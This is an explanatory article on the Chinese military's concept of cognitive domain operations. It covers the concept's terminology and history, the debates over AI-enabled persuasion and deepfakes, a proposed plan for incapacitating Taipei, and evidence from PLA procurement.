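# Cognitive domain operations: the Chinese military's concept of an AI-enabled contest over human cognition

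## What the Chinese military means by cognitive domain operations and mind superiority

Cognitive domain operations (认知域作战) is the term writers in the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, use for operations to influence how people perceive, reason and decide, in peacetime as well as in war. The goal of these operations is mind superiority (制脑权), which means shaping or even controlling an opponent's thinking while protecting one's own. The idea of a cognitive domain came to China from American doctrine in the early 2000s. PLA theorists combined it with older Chinese thinking about psychological warfare and winning without battle, and since the late 2010s they have increasingly tied it to artificial intelligence (AI) and brain science. Some argue that the human mind will become the decisive place of conflict once machines do much of the fighting.

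### Who writes about it, and with what authority

The PLA has published no formal doctrine for psychological warfare, so outsiders piece the concept together from books, journals and newspapers, some much more authoritative than others. *Chinese Next-Generation Psychological Warfare* (Beauchamp-Mustafaga, 2023), written for the American research organisation RAND, is one of the fullest attempts. Beauchamp-Mustafaga found no single text that gives a definitive account of the PLA's thinking.

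The official dictionary of military terms is the most authoritative source for definitions because an all-army committee compiles it. The 2011 edition has entries for the older kinds of psychological and propaganda warfare but none for the newer cognitive terms. Those terms caught on only later, as Beauchamp-Mustafaga (2024) told a commission of the US Congress in *Exploring the Implications of Generative AI for Chinese Military Cyber-Enabled Influence Operations*. The Academy of Military Science (AMS), the PLA's main research institute, and the National Defense University (NDU) each publish a textbook titled *Science of Military Strategy*. These textbooks are the next most authoritative sources and come closest to an institutional view, but they mention the cognitive domain mostly in passing.

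Most of the detail comes from less authoritative sources. Researchers writing in journals such as *China Military Science* and *National Defense Technology* propose ideas, compete for funding and contradict one another. *PLA Daily*, the newspaper of the armed forces, prints short signed essays. An essay there is good evidence that an idea is circulating, but not that commanders have adopted it. Essays by senior figures carry more weight, such as the one on cognitive domain operations that Guo Yunfei, president of the PLA's Information Engineering University, published in *PLA Daily* in June 2020.

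### The domain and the goal

The standard definition of the domain comes from an October 2017 *PLA Daily* essay by Zhu Xueling and Zeng Huafeng. Zeng, a theorist at the National University of Defense Technology (NUDT), had already done much to popularise the subject with a 2014 book on mind superiority, written with a colleague, Shi Haiming. Zhu and Zeng describe cognitive space as "the area in which feelings, perception, understanding, beliefs, and values exist" and "the field of decision-making through reasoning", as translated in *Cognitive Domain Operations* (Beauchamp-Mustafaga, 2019). They say it includes leadership, morale, cohesion, training, situational awareness and public opinion.

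The cognitive domain is very broad. It includes both a nation's sense of its own history and a general's estimate of where the enemy's tanks are. *中国人民解放軍が想定する認知域作戦の特徴* (長沼 [Naganuma], 2025), a Japanese study of *PLA Daily* essays, found that PLA authors use "cognitive domain" and "cognitive space" with overlapping and shifting meanings. The character for "domain" (域) can mean a territory, a field such as politics or economics, or a dimension of war.

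In PLA theory, a force must win control of each domain, such as command of the air (制空权), of the sea (制海权) and of information (制信息权). Once theorists had named the mind as a domain, they wanted an equivalent form of control over it. Zeng's 2017 essay defines control of cognitive space in extremely ambitious terms, as influencing and even dominating a country's public and elites until the country gives up its own social system and path of development without a battle. Beauchamp-Mustafaga concedes that Zeng may be "somewhat bombastic".

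In an interview with *PLA Daily* in June 2014, Zeng had named four tactics for getting there:

- manipulating perception, through propaganda narratives;
- cutting off historical memory, so that the target becomes open to new values;
- changing ways of thinking, by working on the ideology of elites;
- deconstructing symbols, so as to put national identity in doubt.

All four work slowly and act on a society rather than an army. None needs AI or a device that touches the brain, so a capable propaganda ministry could have tried them all in 1950.

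English translations add a further muddle, because several Chinese terms look alike and translators have given some of them the same name.

| Chinese term | Word for word | English renderings | Usual sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| 制脑权 | power to control the brain | mind superiority, command of the mind, mind dominance, "brain control" | The goal of cognitive domain operations |
| 制智权 | power to control intelligence | intelligence control, command of knowledge | Either the same goal or a neighbouring one |
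| 制认知权 | power to control cognition | command of cognition | The same goal, named after the domain |
| 控脑 | control the brain | brain control | Acting on an enemy's brain from outside |
| 脑控 | brain controls | brain-controlled | Steering machines by thought |

The translation "brain control" is best avoided because it suggests a device, whereas Zeng mostly had stories and symbols in mind. PLA authors themselves confuse the terms in the last two rows. The NDU editors wrote 脑控 in their 2017 and 2020 textbooks where the context calls for 控脑. Beauchamp-Mustafaga treated 制智权 as another name for mind superiority in 2019, but a group of PLA medical researchers listed the two as separate aims that same year, so it is doubtful that they mean the same thing. 制认知权, which Chen Dongheng used in an April 2022 *PLA Daily* essay, fits the older pattern best because it names a domain rather than an organ.

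### From commanders' decisions to whole societies

Beauchamp-Mustafaga divides the concept's history into three phases. The scheme is useful, though its edges are softer than the dates suggest.

The Chinese concept of cognitive domain operations draws on a report about "network centric warfare" that the US Department of Defense sent Congress in 2001. Network centric warfare is the idea that forces joined by data networks can see, decide and act faster than forces without them. The report distinguished a cognitive domain from the physical and information domains. PLA researchers adopted this division and from 2005 wrote about operations in the cognitive domain. They meant chiefly the reasoning of commanders in wartime, and they did not regard the internet as the main way to influence it. Naganuma has since found an earlier trace, a *PLA Daily* essay of August 2003 that divided cognitive superiority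 into superiority of perception, of knowledge, of psychology and of the decisions based on these.

Between 2013 and 2016 PLA writers shifted their focus from the minds of commanders to those of citizens. They had become interested in what social media could do after protests in Iran in 2009, and the Arab Spring, the wave of uprisings that began in late 2010, alarmed them. In a 2013 article Zeng and Shi set out the idea of "national cognitive security". Two years later the NDU textbook accused unnamed countries of using Twitter and Facebook to launch "colour revolutions", the Chinese and Russian label for popular risings against authoritarian governments.

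In 2016, however, PLA authors began writing about using the same methods on foreign populations, including in peacetime. In 2018, engineers at Base 311, the PLA's only known psychological warfare unit, discussed the equipment that cognitive domain operations would require and named Facebook, Twitter and the messaging service LINE as places to conduct them.

The aim of influencing whole societies is older than this account implies. As early as 2001, the AMS's *Science of Military Strategy* described modern psychological warfare as targeting the entire population of a hostile country and continuing without pause in peacetime. It called this strategic psychological warfare. The means and the label changed after 2013, as social media let a foreign military reach millions of people cheaply. The new label seems to go back to Lu Jixuan, a researcher at the PLA's Nanjing Political Institute, who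 put "cognitive domain operations" in the subtitle of a 2012 book. Naganuma dates its first appearance in *PLA Daily* to about 2015.

### Regime security and the language of defence

The PLA is the armed wing of the Chinese Communist Party, and its first task is to keep the Party in power. Beauchamp-Mustafaga attributes the PLA's interest in cognition more to this task than to admiration for American doctrine. Party leaders have long worried that foreign information could weaken their control over the population, and have described this concern as one of "ideological security" and "cultural security." Zeng and Shi apply this view to the fall of the Soviet Union in their 2014 book, arguing that the United States waged a "quiet war" on Soviet minds until the words country, nation and politics had lost their meaning. The effects Zeng expects mind superiority to have on an enemy closely resemble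 what the Party fears could happen to itself.

Between 2012 and 2014, a team at NUDT studied subliminal messages, which are too faint or brief to notice consciously. According to the title of the government grant, the purpose was to cultivate the "core values" of the PLA's own soldiers.

PLA authors are partly sincere when they present their work as defence, but the framing is also convenient. A foreign programme, real or imagined, helps justify a research budget, and a writer who describes what the Americans do can explain a method in detail without proposing that China use it. Sometimes a warning leads directly to a proposal. In 2017, three NUDT researchers warned in the journal *National Defense* that ideological infiltration always begins with a concept, then immediately urged China to pay attention to designing and spreading concepts of its own. Beauchamp-Mustafaga concludes that the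 stress on foreign threats should not clear the PLA of offensive intent. That seems right, but an article about an American method does not prove that China plans to copy it.

### What separates it from older terms

The PLA concept closest to cognitive domain operations is the "three warfares" (三战), a framework it developed in the early and mid-2000s. The 2011 dictionary defines each of the three. Psychological warfare uses information and media to affect the mind and behaviour of a target, in practice mostly enemy leaders and troops. Public opinion warfare uses the media to create a favourable climate of opinion among the enemy's population and abroad. Legal warfare uses law to justify China's actions and discredit the opponent's.

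All of this belongs to the period of informatized warfare (信息化战争), the PLA's term for war organised around information networks. Its theorists expect the next stage to be intelligentized warfare (智能化战争), organised around AI. Beauchamp-Mustafaga reads cognitive domain operations as the three warfares updated for that stage. The three warfares are also defined by their tools and audiences, whereas cognitive domain operations are defined by their effect on the mind. Anything that changes what happens in someone's mind can qualify, so the term tends to absorb related concepts.

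PLA authors disagree about whether psychological warfare belongs in the cognitive domain. In a 2021 article on the warfare of whole systems, Zhao Guohong put psychological, public opinion and legal warfare in a separate "societal" domain. Zhao reserved the cognitive domain for accurate judgement and sound decisions, with "algorithmic warfare" among the methods. Guo Yunfei's 2020 essay instead treated cognitive domain operations as a new name for psychological warfare, which it traced back to the drums of ancient armies. No authoritative text resolves the disagreement.

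Information warfare (信息战) is a contest over who can collect, move and trust information, and deny it to the other side. Jamming a radar is information warfare even if nobody's beliefs change. Cognitive domain operations concern how people interpret the information that reaches them. The two overlap heavily, since most ways of influencing people's thinking use networks, and PLA textbooks have long treated psychological attack as part of information operations.

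Cognitive domain operations are harder to distinguish from ordinary propaganda, because a military message and a Party message may be identical. Naganuma separates the two by organisation and purpose. The Party's propaganda and united front departments work to spread its account of the world and to win over or split groups outside the Party. PLA writers describe cognitive domain operations as contributing to military victory, ideally without a fight and otherwise with only a little fighting. The distinction is not firm. In October 2023 China's state broadcaster called for a stronger ability to win "cognitive war", which Naganuma notes was a rare public use of the phrase by a civilian body.

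The same *PLA Daily* essays describe cognitive domain operations in fairly consistent terms. In an October 2022 essay, Liu Shuguang described a contest of consciousness and thought that disregards the boundary between peace and war. The attacker selects, processes and transmits information to influence judgement, change understanding and win people over, and so turn real events to its advantage. The targets range from heads of government, soldiers and social elites to the general public. The hoped-for results include an army that loses its will to resist, commanders who make wrong decisions, and citizens who no longer trust their government.

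### The four "brain" strands

A different list turns up where PLA authors write about technology. It has four strands, and Guo's 2020 essay gives the best-known version.

*Reading the brain* (读脑) means extracting information from it, for instance by using a brain scan to reconstruct what a person sees. *Controlling the brain* (控脑) means using electricity, magnetism or other outside stimuli to disturb or direct its activity; Guo imagines enemy soldiers changing their orders or dropping their weapons. *Strengthening the brain* (强脑) means using similar techniques to improve one's own troops' attention, training and resistance to stress. *Imitating the brain* (类脑) means building chips and robots that process information as neurons do.

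Beauchamp-Mustafaga presents these as the four main aspects of cognitive domain operations, but they look more like a research agenda for military brain science. Only reading and controlling are aimed at an enemy, and imitation is a branch of computing. Zeng's four tactics of 2014 have no obvious place among them, since breaking a nation's attachment to its symbols involves neither reading a brain nor stimulating one. The concept has two halves that have never been fully joined. Zeng writes about influencing countries through meaning, while Guo writes about affecting individual soldiers and commanders through the nervous system.

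### Three test cases

If the PLA forged a video of an enemy commander ordering a retreat, nearly every usage of these terms would cover it. NUDT researchers proposed something close to it in December 2011, when they suggested imitating the voices of national leaders and battlefield commanders to mislead an adversary's decision-makers. The forged video fits Liu's definition exactly, and under the PLA's 2006 textbook on campaigns it would count as an attack on the enemy's "psychology of understanding". It fits poorly only with Zeng's tactics, which concern the beliefs of a people rather than a single order.

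The sources disagree about whether weapons that act on the body, such as lasers that dazzle pilots, count as cognitive weapons. A 2009 PLA textbook lists laser dazzlers among "psychological warfare weapons", and NUDT researchers in 2018 put light waves, along with microwaves, under "cognitive interference technology". The 2006 textbook gives the argument for including such weapons, which is that they strike the body but their true object is the will. Liu's definition excludes laser dazzlers because they carry no information. A 2013 AMS textbook discusses lasers under electronic warfare and mentions damage to eyesight only in passing. The narrower reading is better, because dazzling impairs a pilot's sight rather than judgement, and a definition that covered every injury to perception would also cover smokescreens.

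In 2018 the US military accused China of aiming lasers at American pilots near the PLA's base in Djibouti. Beauchamp-Mustafaga finds strong evidence that the PLA has developed and used laser weapons, but no conclusive evidence on whether it intended them as psychological warfare.

False data fed to an enemy's AI is the hardest of the three to classify. Zeng places cognitive space in the minds of the people taking part in the struggle, which implies that a machine has none. On that view, corrupting a target-recognition system would be a cyber or information attack, and would become a cognitive one only when a human commander believed the output and acted on it. Older PLA writing covers attacks that reach a commander this way. The 2013 AMS text recommended planting false information in an enemy's information system so that its command decides wrongly, and researchers on "cyber psychological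 warfare" have discussed doing the same to an intelligence process. If, as in Zhao's scheme, the cognitive domain is wherever judgement and decision happen and includes algorithmic warfare, then deceiving an algorithm can count as a cognitive attack even with no human in the loop. Which reading the PLA adopts matters more as armies hand more decisions to software.

### Claims about secret brain weapons

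Talk of Chinese "brain weapons" goes well beyond the evidence. In November 2020 Jin Canrong, a professor at Renmin University in Beijing, reportedly said that Chinese troops had driven Indian soldiers off a disputed height with a microwave weapon. The Indian army called the story baseless, and nobody has substantiated it. Beauchamp-Mustafaga mentioned the unexplained illnesses of American consular staff in Guangzhou in 2018 among hints that China was already using such devices, but noted that no specific country had been blamed. Nothing about the illnesses links them to the PLA. Zeng made a similar claim about the United States, writing that it had used brain-control weapons in Iraq, based on a Pentagon plan that Beauchamp-Mustafaga could not identify.

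Some in the PLA are sceptical too. Brain scanners and similar instruments cannot be used covertly or from a distance, so they are poorly suited to reading an enemy general's mind. A 2021 essay in *PLA Daily* doubted that military brain science would produce results soon. In 2019 military medical researchers criticised colleagues, including Feng Zhengzhi of the Third Military Medical University, for their enthusiasm about "neocortical warfare", an American concept from the 1990s that, by the critics' count, foreign researchers had largely dropped by 2004. The same year Feng and a co-author proposed a "psycho-virus" that would enter the mind through a brain-computer interface, a device that links neural activity to a machine, but they conceded that they did not know how it would cause harm.

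## The argument that cognition decides AI-driven wars

The PLA authors who call cognition the decisive domain do not need brain weapons to make their case. Their argument has three premises, which different authors supply:

1. Unless one side annihilates the other, a war ends when the loser decides to stop, so victory is a change of mind.
2. As machines take over the fighting, the decisions that people still make matter more.
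3. AI lets an attacker read those decisions and steer them.

If all three hold, control of cognition decides the war, and the role of missiles and troops is to help change the enemy's mind.

### A war ends when the loser decides to stop

PLA planners have long hoped to win by paralysing an enemy's forces and networks with as little destruction as possible. A group of PLA writers, many of them specialists in influence operations, build on this idea. As Beauchamp-Mustafaga told the US commission in 2024, they reason that an enemy who still has an army will surrender only by choice, and that this choice is psychological. The group includes Chen Dongheng, Pu Duanhua and Zhao Quanhong, whose July 2022 essay in *PLA Daily* called cognitive domain operations the key to winning modern warfare.

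This seems accurate as a description of how most wars end, but it doesn't explain what changes the loser's mind. In *New Tech, New Concepts*, Koichiro Takagi (2022), a colonel in Japan's Ground Self-Defense Force, compared the Chinese idea with the theories of Giulio Douhet, an Italian who wrote about air power in the 1920s. Douhet expected bombers to terrify the citizens of enemy capitals into demanding peace. Air forces bombed cities throughout the Second World War, but no country surrendered because of the bombing alone, and defenders developed radar and anti-aircraft guns. Takagi suggested that attempts to break an enemy's will with AI could fail in the same way. Takagi did not rule out success, and cited the German tank offensive through the Ardennes in 1940 as a case where a new way of using a technology won quickly.

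The war in Ukraine is a more recent test. In 2014 Russia's denials and its story of persecuted Russian speakers helped it take Crimea before other countries reacted. A similar story in 2022 worked inside Russia but persuaded few people abroad. President Zelensky stayed in Kyiv, and the United States had already published intelligence about Russia's plans. By that summer Ukraine was clearly winning over foreign opinion, which brought it weapons. But Takagi (2022), in *The Future of China's Cognitive Warfare*, pointed out that soldiers with drones and Javelin missiles saved Kyiv, and concluded that cognitive warfare cannot win a war by itself.

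Chu Zhaofeng and Zhu Pengjin of NUDT read the same war differently in *俄乌冲突中的认知域对抗* (2024). They argue that Western governments and media weakened Russian public support for the war and constrained Russia's leaders. They describe this campaign as closely coordinated with Western support for Ukraine's ground operations, and credit the combination with affecting the course of the fighting. This is the best reply to the comparison with Douhet, since it does not require persuasion to work alone. But accepting it means giving up the promise of victory without battle, and leaves only the advice, which few soldiers would dispute, that force and persuasion should push towards the same decision.

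### Machines fight and people decide

In a 2019 article on the PLA's political work, which includes keeping its own troops loyal and demoralising the enemy's, Sun Wei argued that human decisions were becoming more important. Sun expected unmanned platforms to do most of the fighting, so armies would lose machines but hardly any people. Damage would no longer be a good measure of success, and attacks would shift towards the enemy's decision-makers and the psychology of its soldiers and civilians. Li Tianxia and Li Zonghui argued in *PLA Daily* in 2021 that strategic confrontation was increasingly a psychological contest between commanders. Wu Mingxi, a military futurist at the Chinese Academy of Ordnance Science, went furthest in a 2020 book, treating all conflict in the era of intelligentized warfare as cognitive conflict.

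Sun's reasoning has a gap. Deaths are one of the main things that turn a public against a war, so a country that loses only drones has less reason to give in. It may also stop fighting because it has run out of drones, without any change in opinion.

Another difficulty is that machines may also take over the decisions. Takagi (2025), in *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?*, found writers in *PLA Daily* who expect AI to advance from advising commanders to drafting whole plans, and finally to dominating battlefield decisions. An attacker would then have fewer human decisions to influence.

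One reply to this is that most PLA writing keeps a person in charge. Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, searched more than 145,000 *PLA Daily* articles published between January 2018 and June 2026. Articles that explicitly left the final decision or responsibility with a human commander rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025. The usual reason given was that only a person can bear responsibility for war. Articles mentioning AI also rose, from 967 to 2,513, so the share insisting on human authority grew only from about 5 to 6 per cent, which suggests the commitment has been fairly steady.

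The premise is strongest for the decision to keep fighting, which a government makes no matter who flies the drones. It is weaker for the many smaller decisions in a battle, which armies have more reason to automate. In the 2023 RAND study, Beauchamp-Mustafaga also wrote that it is unclear whether PLA authors believe human decisions are becoming more important, or only that technology is making them easier to influence. If they mean the latter, the argument depends entirely on whether AI can influence those decisions as they hope.

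### Reading and steering a decision

PLA researchers divide a psychological operation into five steps: collecting information on the target, creating content, transmitting it, waiting while the target processes it, and gathering feedback on the effect. The attacker cannot observe the fourth step because it happens in the target's mind. Cognitive modelling (认知建模) is meant to compensate for this by using a computer model of a person or group to predict how they will decide.

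In 2018 three NDUT researchers, Wang Ruifa, Luo Yuyan and Liao Dongsheng, proposed using such models to test theories of influence, train the people who carry out operations and judge whether an operation has worked. Other PLA authors expect much more. Liu Yongdan and Zhang Yu wrote in *China Military Science* in 2016 that data collected in peacetime would allow accurate predictions of how an enemy's government and public would view a war, and how large a war they would tolerate. In 2017 NDU researchers built a deep-learning model of deterrence decisions, with a database of 20 deterrent actions. Qi Jianguo, a former deputy chief of staff of the PLA, has claimed that whoever leads in the new generation of AI will be able to control human cognition. More recently, PLA authors writing about ChatGPT have discussed "precision cognitive attacks", which fit messages to the profile of an individual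 or a small group.

None of this shows that the method works on a foreign leader. The NUDT team conceded that existing models could not give complete insight into a mind, and noted that samples are much easier to gather from one's own soldiers than from an enemy. As Beauchamp-Mustafaga points out, a model built on Chinese troops could give wrong answers about foreign decision-makers, a risk missing from the PLA writings in the RAND study. Some PLA researchers have acknowledged that they struggle to produce credible results. Heads of government also seldom decide whether to go to war, so however much computing power a modeller has, there are few past cases to learn from and almost no chance to check a forecast before relying on it.

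The attacker may not need a perfect forecast, however. *PLA Daily* essays in Takagi's 2025 survey compare targeting in cognitive operations to Western companies' use of browsing and shopping records to choose advertisements. An advertiser profits if a small fraction of a large audience responds, and propaganda aimed at a whole population could succeed in a similar way. But a surrender depends on a handful of people making one particular choice, so slightly better odds help much less. The premise is therefore plausible for the public but unproven for leaders, whose decisions matter most to the argument.

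### A plan for incapacitating Taipei

The most detailed known attempt to turn this argument into a military plan is a March 2025 article in *Military Art*, China's leading internal journal of military theory. The Central Military Commission, which commands the PLA, oversees the journal and limits its official circulation to restricted military channels. The article proposes "all-domain megacity incapacitation warfare" (大型城市全域失能战). Wang and Beauchamp-Mustafaga (2026) analyse the article in *Total War on Taipei* and explain why it deserves attention.

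The authors include Lieutenant Colonel Li Hengrui and Senior Colonel Cheng Jinming of the AMS, where Cheng leads a research institute. Another is Lieutenant Colonel Wang Haiyuan, an instructor at the command college of the People's Armed Police, a force that helps control the population inside China and could do the same in Taiwan. The names of Li and Wang also appear on a 2019 article about joint operations in future "smart cities". The 2025 article never names Taipei, but its authors discuss guarding against intervention by a "strong enemy", their term for the United States, and claim legal legitimacy and emotional resonance for taking the city.

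"Incapacitation" used to refer to weapons such as lasers and loud noise that subdue soldiers without killing them. Li and colleagues extend the term to a city and its residents. They propose three lines of effort to make Taipei submit without the PLA having to occupy the whole city or wipe out its defenders.

*Blockade* would stop supplies and information from reaching Taipei. The PLA would besiege the city, try to strike incoming aid, and hit command centres and communication hubs. It would also use jamming, cyberattacks and deepfakes against military information systems, news networks and social media. Residents would have little reason to expect rescue and would hear little that contradicted Beijing.

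*Precision strike* would remove the city's ability to support a defence. Drones and special forces would attack commanders, key facilities and the operators of critical equipment. Special forces would also seize sites such as power grids and maintenance depots, or bribe their way into them. Other targets include runways, electrical substations, sewage treatment plants and backup systems. Li and colleagues would spare power plants, reservoirs and air traffic control towers, which are hard to rebuild and which an occupier would need. The damage is meant to make further resistance look pointless, because the city could neither fight effectively nor recover.

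*Cognitive attack* would offer people a reason to give up. The PLA would place soldiers and civilians in separate "information bubbles", using recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and "information munitions" hidden in videos and images on platforms such as Meta and TikTok. The messages would present Beijing's cause as just and accuse Taiwan's leaders of wrongdoing. The article calls this the "optimal means" of taking the city because it should end the fighting quickly.

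The plan changes an established PLA idea called systems confrontation, which holds that modern wars are fought between whole systems of forces, networks and command. An army can paralyse such a system without destroying it. PLA planners have traditionally tried to do so by cutting off the information that enemy forces need, and have generally avoided civilian targets. Li and colleagues instead mainly target the enemy's willingness to keep fighting, and they treat all of Taipei as the system under attack. They also want Chinese civilians to produce much of the cognitive effect, under a national body that coordinates them with the military.

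The use of civilians comes from "national total war", which Wang and Beauchamp-Mustafaga describe as part of China's official military strategy. The term refers to building up civilian institutions in peacetime, including the media and the financial system, so that they can support the armed forces in a conflict. It does not mean war without limits. Chinese leaders developed the strategy after mobilising society against the coronavirus pandemic, and PLA analysts found further support for it in the war in Ukraine. Some of them now believe that American officials deliberately predicted a quick end to that war so that Russia would underestimate the Ukrainians, a trick they call a "cognitive smoke bomb". China lacks some of the means these analysts attribute to the United States, such as a broad network of allies and a resilient satellite constellation like Starlink. It has also yet to show that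 it can coordinate the whole nation as the strategy requires.

The strategy is official, but the plan for Taipei is only a proposal. Wang and Beauchamp-Mustafaga would look for signs of the plan's adoption in future exercises focused on Taiwan and in continued spending on the capabilities it requires.

The proposal has at least two weaknesses. If the PLA cuts Taipei's networks, its videos will not reach their intended audience. Planners could spread their messages before the attack or leave selected channels open, but each open channel would also carry news from outside. The plan also requires residents to believe that Beijing means well while its forces destroy their sewage plants and substations, which raises the same problem as Douhet's theory. Nobody has good evidence on how Taipei would respond. Survey respondents can only imagine what they would do in a war, and most public American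 wargames concentrate on physical combat.

### How far the PLA accepts the argument

The view that cognition is the new focus of war was not the PLA's official position when Beauchamp-Mustafaga testified in 2024. The NDU's 2020 *Science of Military Strategy* lists space, networks, the deep sea, the polar regions, biology and intelligence as new domains of warfare. Elsewhere, the textbook lists 智, which can mean either knowledge or cognition, as only one of seven domains in which forces must operate together. China's 2019 defence white paper mentions intelligentized warfare but, as Naganuma notes, does not mention cognitive domain operations. Official texts tend to lag behind debate, so they are only weak evidence of what planners think today.

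Takagi's 2025 survey gives a rough idea of what PLA authors want from AI. Takagi read all of the roughly 370 military theory articles that *PLA Daily* published in 2023 and found that 132 discussed military AI.

| Use of AI | Articles in 2023 |
|---|---|
| Military decision-making | 40 |
| Unmanned weapons | 27 |
| Cognitive domain operations | 14 |
| Situational awareness | 10 |

The articles on decision-making were mainly about helping the PLA's own commanders decide faster and better, so they should not be added to the cognitive total. Cognitive operations account for about one in nine of the AI articles, which is good evidence that the subject was a minority interest on the newspaper's theory pages that year. The share does not show how much the PLA spends on cognitive operations, what officers privately believe or what they write in restricted journals such as *Military Art*. It also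 leaves out essays on cognitive operations that never mention AI. Lim similarly treats the larger *PLA Daily* count only as a record of what the institution repeatedly allows into print.

Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion from a different sample in *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, which reviewed more than 100 articles from 16 journals and newspapers related to the PLA. They found that the PLA mainly intends to use AI to improve its "kill chains", the steps from finding a target to striking it.

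Takagi's view has changed with this evidence. In April 2022 Takagi wrote that the core of intelligentized warfare was direct control of the enemy's will, including that of presidents, legislators and senior commanders. Takagi took one example from a book by Pang Hongliang, a Chinese strategist who has promoted intelligentized warfare since 2004. Pang imagined a tiny robot, perhaps disguised as an animal, that slips into a leader's room and threatens the leader or the leader's family, while online bots prepare the public to accept the resulting change of policy. Takagi acknowledged that this was not an official plan, but took it seriously because the Chinese government had adopted intelligentized warfare in 2019. That inference was weak, because a government can accept that AI will transform war without accepting everything Pang says about it.

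Takagi reached a more modest conclusion by March 2026, after studying *PLA Daily* theory essays from 2023 and 2024. *How China Views the Cognitive Element of a War for Taiwan* (Takagi, 2026) reports that PLA authors discuss cognitive operations mainly as mass persuasion, and that the direct manipulation of senior decision-makers remains "largely theoretical". The later judgement is better supported because it draws on two years of essays by many authors. The Taipei plan also mostly fits it, since the plan directs its messages at soldiers and civilians but proposes decapitation strikes against enemy commanders.

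### When the predicted concession does not come

Beauchamp-Mustafaga concluded in 2023 that most of the new psychological warfare tools were unlikely to change China's strategic behaviour or have major implications for the United States. The exception was a future in which Beijing believed it could predict its opponents' decisions. Its confidence would then matter more than the quality of its predictions, and could be dangerous even if the tools did not work.

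Beauchamp-Mustafaga illustrates this with a crisis in which the PLA advises China's leaders that the United States will back down if it suddenly loses an aircraft carrier. China disables one with a missile or a cyberattack. Washington responds by sending two more carrier strike groups to the Pacific.

A bad model could cause such an attack by overestimating the chance of an American concession. Suppose the harm to Beijing from a failed strike would be nine times the gain from a successful one. The strike would then be worth the risk only if the chance of a concession were above 90 per cent. Leaders who thought the odds were even would hold back, but they would attack if they trusted a model that put the chance at 95 per cent, even though the real odds had not changed.

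Once the prediction has failed, China's leaders have no good options. They could retreat after attacking an American warship, which would be humiliating and might not end the crisis. They could also decide that the model was right about American psychology but that they had applied too little pressure, and strike again. Beauchamp-Mustafaga warns only that they might respond unpredictably.

False confidence could build well before a crisis. If the PLA believed that its propaganda had made American officials doubt Japan's reliability as an ally, it might threaten Japan early in a conflict and expect Washington to give way. Beijing might also test its predictions on a small target, such as the Taiwan-held Pratas Islands. If the United States did nothing, Chinese leaders could take this as proof that their model worked, even if Washington thought the islands were not worth a war.

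How likely all this is depends on whether China's leaders share the enthusiasts' beliefs, and Beauchamp-Mustafaga could not tell whether those beliefs were mainstream even within the PLA. Somewhat reassuringly, Takagi found in a 2025 survey that *PLA Daily* authors were well aware that enemies can contaminate data, that AI trained on biased data can malfunction, and that fast-moving systems can escalate a war before politicians can react.

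Lim describes how false confidence could develop despite this awareness. Purges have removed five of the six members Xi Jinping appointed to the Central Military Commission in 2022. Officers who have watched their superiors disappear have good reason to report what the leadership wants to hear, and AI systems that support command decisions will learn from those reports. Lim found many *PLA Daily* articles on poor data and a growing number on falsified data, but none that connected the purges to the data military AI would use. Lim is concerned with reports on matters such as readiness and logistics, and systems that rely mostly on sensors are much less exposed to this problem. But a model of how an American president thinks would depend heavily on the judgement of Chinese intelligence analysts, who face the same pressure to please the leadership.

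## How AI is meant to influence minds, and what has been observed

PLA writers hope AI can help with all five steps of a psychological operation, from collecting information on the target to measuring the effect. In about March 2023, four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, they began to pay close attention to generative AI, which produces new text, images, sound or video. Most have applied it to tactics they already had in mind.

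### What AI would add at each step

In June 2023 Chen Changxiao and co-authors proposed in the magazine *Military Digest* to analyse people's preferences and build "personalized user portraits" from large amounts of data, which would guide "precision cognitive attacks". Social media already let propagandists choose who sees a message. Beauchamp-Mustafaga told the US commission in 2024 that generative AI could also tailor the message to each recipient.

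AI would make content cheaper to create and more convincing. PLA researchers have been interested in manipulated content since at least 2005 and in manipulated video since at least 2011, so deepfakes, which are synthetic recordings of real people, offer a way to do something they have long wanted to do. Language models may help even more, because PLA authors have long complained of poor foreign-language skills and a weak grasp of other cultures. The models solve much of the first problem, though a *PLA Daily* essay in May 2023 expressed doubt that AI could handle puns and historical allusions without a lot of context.

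Transmission would rely on social bots, which are software-run accounts that pass for people. An April 2023 article, co-written by a researcher at an institute that supplies the PLA with command systems, predicted that bots built on ChatGPT could have personalities and hold long conversations, and would be harder to notice than human commenters following a script. Long Yameng and Zhou Yang proposed a cruder use in 2022, calling for "information bombing" to drown out an enemy's social networks. Chen and co-authors wanted to divide a society by using automated delivery to create "information cocoons", groups whose members mostly see what they already agree with. They noted that doing this by hand was expensive and easy to spot.

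AI can do little to influence how a target thinks about a message, unless the target is using a chatbot to help them think. PLA authors worry that people who consult Western models every day will absorb Western values. Beauchamp-Mustafaga found no PLA text that urged China to build biased models for foreigners, but noted that Chinese censorship rules would probably make the models biased anyway.

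In the last step, software can count shares, estimate the mood of replies and use the results to choose the next message. These counts and estimates measure reactions rather than beliefs, since people also share videos to mock them.

PLA authors have doubts too. In March 2023, Hu Xiaofeng, a well-known PLA researcher, warned against both underestimating and overestimating generative AI, citing problems with training data and transparency. Operators also face a political risk, because they would have to answer for anything a model produced that the Party forbids. Some units may therefore avoid the technology or settle for a safer but weaker model.

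### Evidence that the PLA is acting on these ideas

The 2018 article on equipment, written by engineers at Base 311, is better evidence than most essays because the base carries out influence operations. Beauchamp-Mustafaga thinks the article probably reflected preparations to interfere in Taiwan's local elections that year. The base has historically concentrated on Taiwan, and the article named platforms that are popular there.

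Li Bicheng's work shows a longer effort to build a complete system. Li spent years at PLA research institutions before becoming a professor at Huaqiao University, and still receives PLA funding. By 2016 Li was designing a system to create and distribute false content online. Three years later Li and co-authors, one of them from Base 311, complained that the PLA's posts were mechanical and ignored the supposed writer's age, job and personality, so platforms easily identified and deleted them. The complaint suggests that the PLA was already posting under false identities. Li proposed having AI both write and distribute the posts.

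The strongest evidence comes from what the PLA has tried to buy. Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), in *China’s Military AI Wish List*, a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), drew on more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. The requests included:

- an "intelligent deepfake system" with a library of samples in at least ten languages, able to swap faces in videos and generate scenes with sound;
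- a module to detect deepfakes, with four detection models and three sets of test data;
- portable deepfake systems for use in Tibet;
- a tool that would use language models to gather "cognitive domain information" from across the internet and analyse targets;
- a platform to simulate how information spreads through online communities and how opinion changes.

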